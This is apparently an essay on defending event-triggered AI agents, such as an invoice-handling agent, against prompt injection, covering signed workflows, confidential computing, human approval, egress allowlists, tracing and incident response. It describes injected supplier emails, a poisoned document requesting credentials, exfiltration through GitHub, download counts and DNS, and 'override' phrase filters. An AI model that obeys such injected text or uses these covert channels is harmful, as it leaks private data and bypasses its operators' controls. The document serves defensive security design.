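A system prompt that tells the agent to protect private data works only if the model follows it. Code between the model and its tools can block a call regardless of the model's output. In an AWS example, a policy lets an agent start only a function that returns an order's status. The policy limits which tool the agent can use, but the function must still check whose order it returns.

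Defending against the polite request for private data requires such a check on the answer as well as on the lookup. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, which registers each sensitive record with the people who may receive it. If the agent summarises two records, a recipient needs permission for both. Code intercepts every call that writes or shares data, so a model fooled by a friendly request can't skip the check. However, FlowSeal examines the content with a prompted checker, so part of the decision still seems to depend on a model.

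Code outside the model stops calls that break its rules, but not harmful calls that the rules permit. The rules may also be wrong. *APPA* lists what its guarantees depend on, including the program that enforces the rules, the descriptions of the tools and the code that cleans data. A company has to review all of these, and any overly strict rule will block legitimate work.

### Authenticated Workflows, and what a signature proves

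Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, propose checking every request an agent makes or receives. They divide an agent's contacts with the outside into prompts, tools, data and stored context, and require a signature at each. Every agent and tool has its own pair of keys. A caller signs the arguments of its request together with the name of the policy that governs it:

MAC = Sign(*K*, arguments ‖ policy)

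Before the tool runs, a checking program on the receiving side does the following:

1. It verifies the signature with the caller's public key.
2. It confirms that nobody has swapped the policy.
3. It combines all the policies that apply and checks the request against the result.

Afterwards the tool signs its result. This *attestation* lets a later step require proof that an earlier one took place. Each policy consists of allowed resources *R*, denied resources *D* and constraints *C*, such as a maximum amount. Policies combine as

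(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂, the stricter of *C*₁ and *C*₂)

If the company allows payments up to $10,000 and the finance team up to $5,000, the limit is $5,000. No team's policy can permit something the company has denied. When one agent delegates work to another, the second gets only rights that the first has granted and that it holds itself.

A supplier's email could still trick the invoice agent into requesting a payment of $4,800 to a new account. The request would pass all three checks because the agent's signature is valid, the policy name is unchanged, and the amount is under the limit. The signature identifies the agent that sent the request, but not who influenced that agent.

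Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge this in an example where a poisoned document makes a model request a credentials file. The request has a valid signature, and the system blocks it only because a policy forbids file names containing "credential". In their classification, policies stop 10 of the 11 attack patterns they tested. Cryptography alone stops only session fixation, the kind of attack that worked on Amazon's managed Airflow.

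The payments policy could require an attestation from the program that matches invoices to orders. The attestation would have to cover the same invoice, amount and account as the payment. If it proved only that the matching program had run, the agent could match one invoice and pay another.

A missing policy is also a risk because it adds no restrictions. The paper's sample company-wide policy allows every tool, denies credentials and requires proof that a user has logged in. An event-triggered run has no logged-in user, so the invoice company would need a different base policy, which should deny any tool without its own rules.

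### A trusted platform that the cloud operator can't read

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different danger, a compromised or dishonest cloud operator. Its system, Omega, runs many agents inside one *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the processor protects from the operator. Omega extends this protection to the graphics processor that runs the model. It also gives users a signed report of the components that produced a result, including the model and the agent's code.

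Omega also has an enforcement program, outside the agents' reach, that checks their calls to tools and other agents. A policy can name the permitted tools and recipients, limit how often an agent calls a tool, or require the user's permission. The table lists the evidence for each system separately.

| | Rajagopalan and Rao | Bodea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | In written proofs, that accepted requests have valid signatures and that adding a policy never widens permissions | With an automated prover, that a user who verifies Omega's report has a result from a genuine Omega system with the requested components |
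| Tested | 174 cases built from 18 attack variants; the system blocked every attack and no legitimate request | Five kinds of attack on mocked tools; average success fell from about 98% to 0% |
| Assumed | Sound cryptography, trustworthy central services, and checks that an attacker can't bypass | Working security hardware, sound cryptography, a trusted registry, and components that stay as they were when Omega checked them |
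| Missing | A measurement of how well ordinary companies write the policies | Isolation between privilege levels, and a verified start-up, in the prototype |

Neither proof covers the model's judgement. Omega's prover established that the right software ran, and the right software can follow a supplier's malicious email.

The test results also depend on the policies. Bodea and colleagues wrote a policy for each attack scenario, so the 0% shows that a suitable rule works when the defender knows what to forbid. For attacks that alter a money transfer, the rule was to ask the user. Rajagopalan and Rao's 174 cases include the same attacks repeated across different agent frameworks. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, which provides the infrastructure for the design.

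Blocking an attack didn't fully restore the agent's work in Omega's tests. The largest model made the correct tool call for 99% of normal requests, 71.2% when malicious text was present, and 81% when the policies were also on. The smallest of the three models improved only from 18.3% to 27.3% with the policies on. A supplier could therefore still disrupt the invoice service without stealing anything.

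The signing and policy checks in these systems add little delay. Rajagopalan and Rao measured about 0.1 milliseconds to sign a request and slightly less to verify it, but optional checks by a language model added 150 to 500 milliseconds. Omega's policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, compared with about 1.67 seconds for the model's reply. Its other protections add more delay, and each step of an agent's work took 36% longer on average than in ordinary containers. A company therefore has little reason to adopt Omega unless it distrusts its cloud operator.

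### Asking a person before an action that can't be undone

A payment, a deletion or an email to an outsider can do lasting harm even if the company notices the attack minutes later. Human approval can stop these actions even when they have passed every automatic check. It fails if the approver has only the agent's account to rely on, as a maintainer of adk-python would have had after the attack forged the review.

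The approval page should therefore show facts from the company's own records, such as the registered bank account and the order, beside the proposed payment. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a third party's restatement of security guidance from the OWASP community, recommends plain-language summaries that the model didn't write and a preview of what the action will do. The approval should also apply only to the exact payee and amount shown. Otherwise an attacker can change them after approval, as can happen with the text of a GitHub issue. The approval must arrive through a channel the agent can't write to. Airflow failed to ensure this when any task could approve another task's request.

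Fatigue limits how many actions a person can usefully check. Suppose the company receives 200 emails on each of 250 working days, and one in 10,000 is an attack. Someone who had to review every action would see about five attacks a year among 50,000 requests. At a minute each, the reviews would take more than three hours a day, and the person would soon start approving requests without checking them. If the company asks only about new bank accounts and unusually large payments, there might be six requests a day, each worth checking carefully.

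Approval also delays the work until somebody is available, perhaps over a weekend. Quinney describes a page in Google's Workspace Studio where owners find the waiting requests, and rules that require confirmation only when certain data is involved. An event-triggered agent needs such a page because nobody is watching when it starts. The company also has to decide what happens to requests that nobody answers, and letting them expire is safer than approving them automatically.

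### Limiting where data can go

A hijacked agent that can reach any internet address can send secrets to an attacker's server or download more of the attacker's code. An *allowlist* on outgoing traffic permits only approved destinations. It would have interrupted the ShadowRay attackers at several steps, and it works whether the model, a library or a stolen password caused the connection.

An allowlist doesn't check what is sent to an approved destination. Copilot's firewall had to allow GitHub, and Guan sent stolen data there. Meged passed a secret through download counts on Hugging Face. DNS lookups can also get past an allowlist, as Unit 42 showed with Amazon's code interpreter. Most importantly, the invoice agent's job is to write to suppliers, so its replies can carry data out.

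The company can replace the agent's general permission to send email with a small program that sends one of a few templates, such as "the order number is missing", to the supplier's registered address. The agent only chooses the template. With eight templates, that choice reveals at most three bits per email, although the program must also limit how many emails one event can cause. Suppliers get stiffer replies, and staff have to add a destination to the allowlist whenever a legitimate service moves or the company connects a new one.

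### What the official guidance recommends

AWS's guidance for serverless AI lists ten controls, including narrow roles, limited tools, output checks and detailed logs. In December 2025, OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, released a list of ten risks for AI agents, with recommended mitigations. The list drew on more than a year of work and over 100 contributors, according to OWASP (2025). The table compares AWS's controls with the 41 controls that LatticeFlow derived from the OWASP risks.

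| Design | AWS | OWASP's list in LatticeFlow's version |
|---|---|---|
| Origin in every message | Logs record the role and a trace identifier, but not the author of the text | Logs record how each action led to the next; signed messages between agents |
| Separate reader and actor | Separate roles for calling the model, routing and logging | An independent program checks the agent's plan before anything runs |
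| Authorisation outside the model | Roles and tool permissions | A central policy check at each privileged step |
| Human approval | Not among the ten controls | Required for destructive or irreversible actions |
| Outgoing traffic limits | Regional restrictions only | Allowlist of destinations |

OWASP's list is broader and fits event-triggered agents better. Neither column includes figures on how many attacks the controls stop. Expert agreement is a reasonable basis for a checklist, but a company can't use it to decide which control to buy first.

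The phrase filter that AWS recommends against prompt injection is the weakest defence on its list. It flags phrases such as "override", so a supplier who writes "please override the old delivery address" would trigger it, while an attacker could use other words. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a project whose team evaluated several tools for filtering malicious content and included none in its protections for coding agents, because they judged such tools not mature enough.

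A company can also pass some of LatticeFlow's automated checks without being safe. One checks whether the system prompt includes an instruction to distrust input, but an agent with that instruction may still follow instructions in a malicious email. Another always fails for the hosted Claude agents it examines, because their architecture doesn't support the safeguard. A third is more informative because it uses an automated attacker that tries to lure the agent outside its intended use over several turns.

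The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds OWASP's lists accessible but hard to turn into working controls. The report presents Cisco's own framework, but the criticism seems fair. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses the OWASP categories to index 451 incidents and cautions that the categories don't measure severity or real-world risk. It assigned more than one category to 350 of the incidents, which suggests that a company working through the list one risk at a time will miss how the risks combine.

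### Following a run back to its first event

If a suspicious payment appears, the company needs to find the email that led to it. The cloud's logs may show only that the payments role made a request, and a search by time will return many unrelated runs. Copying the first event's identifier into every message and log entry that follows links these records. Each message also has its own identifier and that of its *parent*, the message that led to it.

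| Message | Parent | First event | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | None | E1 | The webhook code accepted an email |
| M2 | E1 | E1 | The reader extracted the invoice fields |
| M3 | M2 | E1 | The acting agent matched an order |
| M4 | M3 | E1 | The acting agent requested a payment |
| M5 | M3 | E1 | The acting agent requested a reply to the supplier |

A search for E1 returns the whole tree, and the parent column shows that M4 and M5 came from the same decision. The same identifier can also be the key for the shared counter that stops loops. If a run combines text from two emails, its log entries need both emails' identifiers.

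The webhook code has to create the identifier itself. If it reused a value from the email, an attacker could copy an old one and mix their activity into someone else's records. The identifier must also be carried through calls to cloud services. On AWS, a program that requests temporary credentials for a role can put the identifier in the session name, which then appears in AWS's audit log. Quinney reports that Workspace Studio's flow identifier similarly appears in the logs of Gmail and Drive.

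AWS recommends recording the prompt version, the input and output, the tool calls, the role and the time as well. These records make an investigation possible but also create another store of suppliers' private data. Performance-monitoring tools often keep only a sample of runs, so their records may omit the attack. The logs belong in an account that the agents can't change. Authenticated Workflows links each entry to the previous one with a hash, which makes later tampering detectable. Omega's log is also tamper-evident.

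### Stopping a run in the right order

During an attack, the company should stop new work before it studies the old.

1. Disable the triggers and schedules that start agents. The webhook code can keep storing emails, so that suppliers' messages aren't lost. Administrators should also look for new schedules, since AgentForger set up its own.
2. Hold the queues. The consumers stop taking messages, but the messages stay in place as evidence. On SQS, raising the retention period to its maximum gives investigators more time.
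3. Revoke the credentials of the affected runs, including API keys and tokens for other services. Changing a Lambda function's role doesn't cancel temporary credentials that AWS has already issued. An administrator can add a policy that refuses all credentials issued before a chosen time.
4. Inspect the logs, stored conversations and backlog with the first event's identifier, then remove the planted tasks before restarting.

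Revoking credentials while the triggers are still active would make every new run fail and retry, which could push genuine invoices into the dead-letter queue. But if an attacker is already using stolen credentials from another computer, revocation has to come first, because disabling the triggers won't stop the attacker.

In Workspace Studio, administrators can pause all flows at once or, to keep other work going, withdraw one permission, such as access to Drive, from a single flow. Companies that run their own agents have to build equivalent controls and practise using them. Stopping everything delays every supplier's invoice, so staff who have never tried it may hesitate.

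### The invoice agent, redesigned

The original agent read the email, opened the finance files and wrote the reply. The redesign gives these jobs to separate programs, each with its own execution identity.

| Component | What it receives | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Webhook code | The signed call and the email | Identify the sender, store the email and queue it for the reader |
| Reader, a model without tools | One email | Return the invoice number, order number, amount, currency, due date and type of question |
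| Checking code | Those six fields and the envelope | Check the formats and look up this supplier's orders |
| Acting agent | The checked fields and matching order | Choose a reply template, request payment or pass the case to an employee |
| Mail program | A template number and supplier | Send the reply to the registered address |
| Payment program | A matched invoice | Pay the supplier's registered account |

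Every component verifies the envelope before it acts. An employee approves large payments and any change to a supplier's bank account, and phones the supplier on the number already on file before making the change. No component that handles a model's output has open internet access.

The company has to pay for a second model call and maintain more roles and code. If one email in ten doesn't fit the fields, employees will handle 20 of the 200 that arrive each day. The company may also find that ordinary code can match most invoices, and keep the acting agent only for mismatches. I think that would be an improvement, because an unnecessary model is one more thing an attacker can influence.

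How would this design handle three hostile emails?

If an outsider forges a direct call to the webhook, the code rejects it because the outsider can't sign it. A real email with a supplier's address forged in the sender field will normally fail the standard checks of whether the domain authorised the message. An email from a lookalike domain that the attacker has registered passes those checks, but the domain isn't in the supplier register. For both kinds of email, the envelope is labelled "unknown sender", the checking code looks up no orders, and an employee decides what to do.

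A thief who has taken over a supplier's real mailbox is harder to stop, because every check on the sender passes and the thief can learn about that supplier's orders. A false invoice for a real open order might be paid, but the money would go to the supplier's registered account. To redirect it, the thief would also have to deceive the employee who phones the supplier.

The injected email comes from a known supplier and tells the model to send out other suppliers' prices. Even if the reader follows the instruction, it has no prices and can't send anything. It can return a rival's order number, but the checking code searches only the sender's orders and won't find it. If it returns an inflated amount, the amount won't match the order and an employee will look at it. The attacker can still make the reader misfile the email or waste paid model time, so the company needs a spending cap for each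 event and each sender.

In the polite request, a supplier asks what the company pays a competitor for the same parts. The reader classifies this as another type of question, so it goes to an employee. If the reader misclassifies it as an order question, the acting agent can see only this supplier's records and choose only from templates that have no place for a competitor's price. The employee might still answer the question, but a supplier could always have tried asking by telephone.
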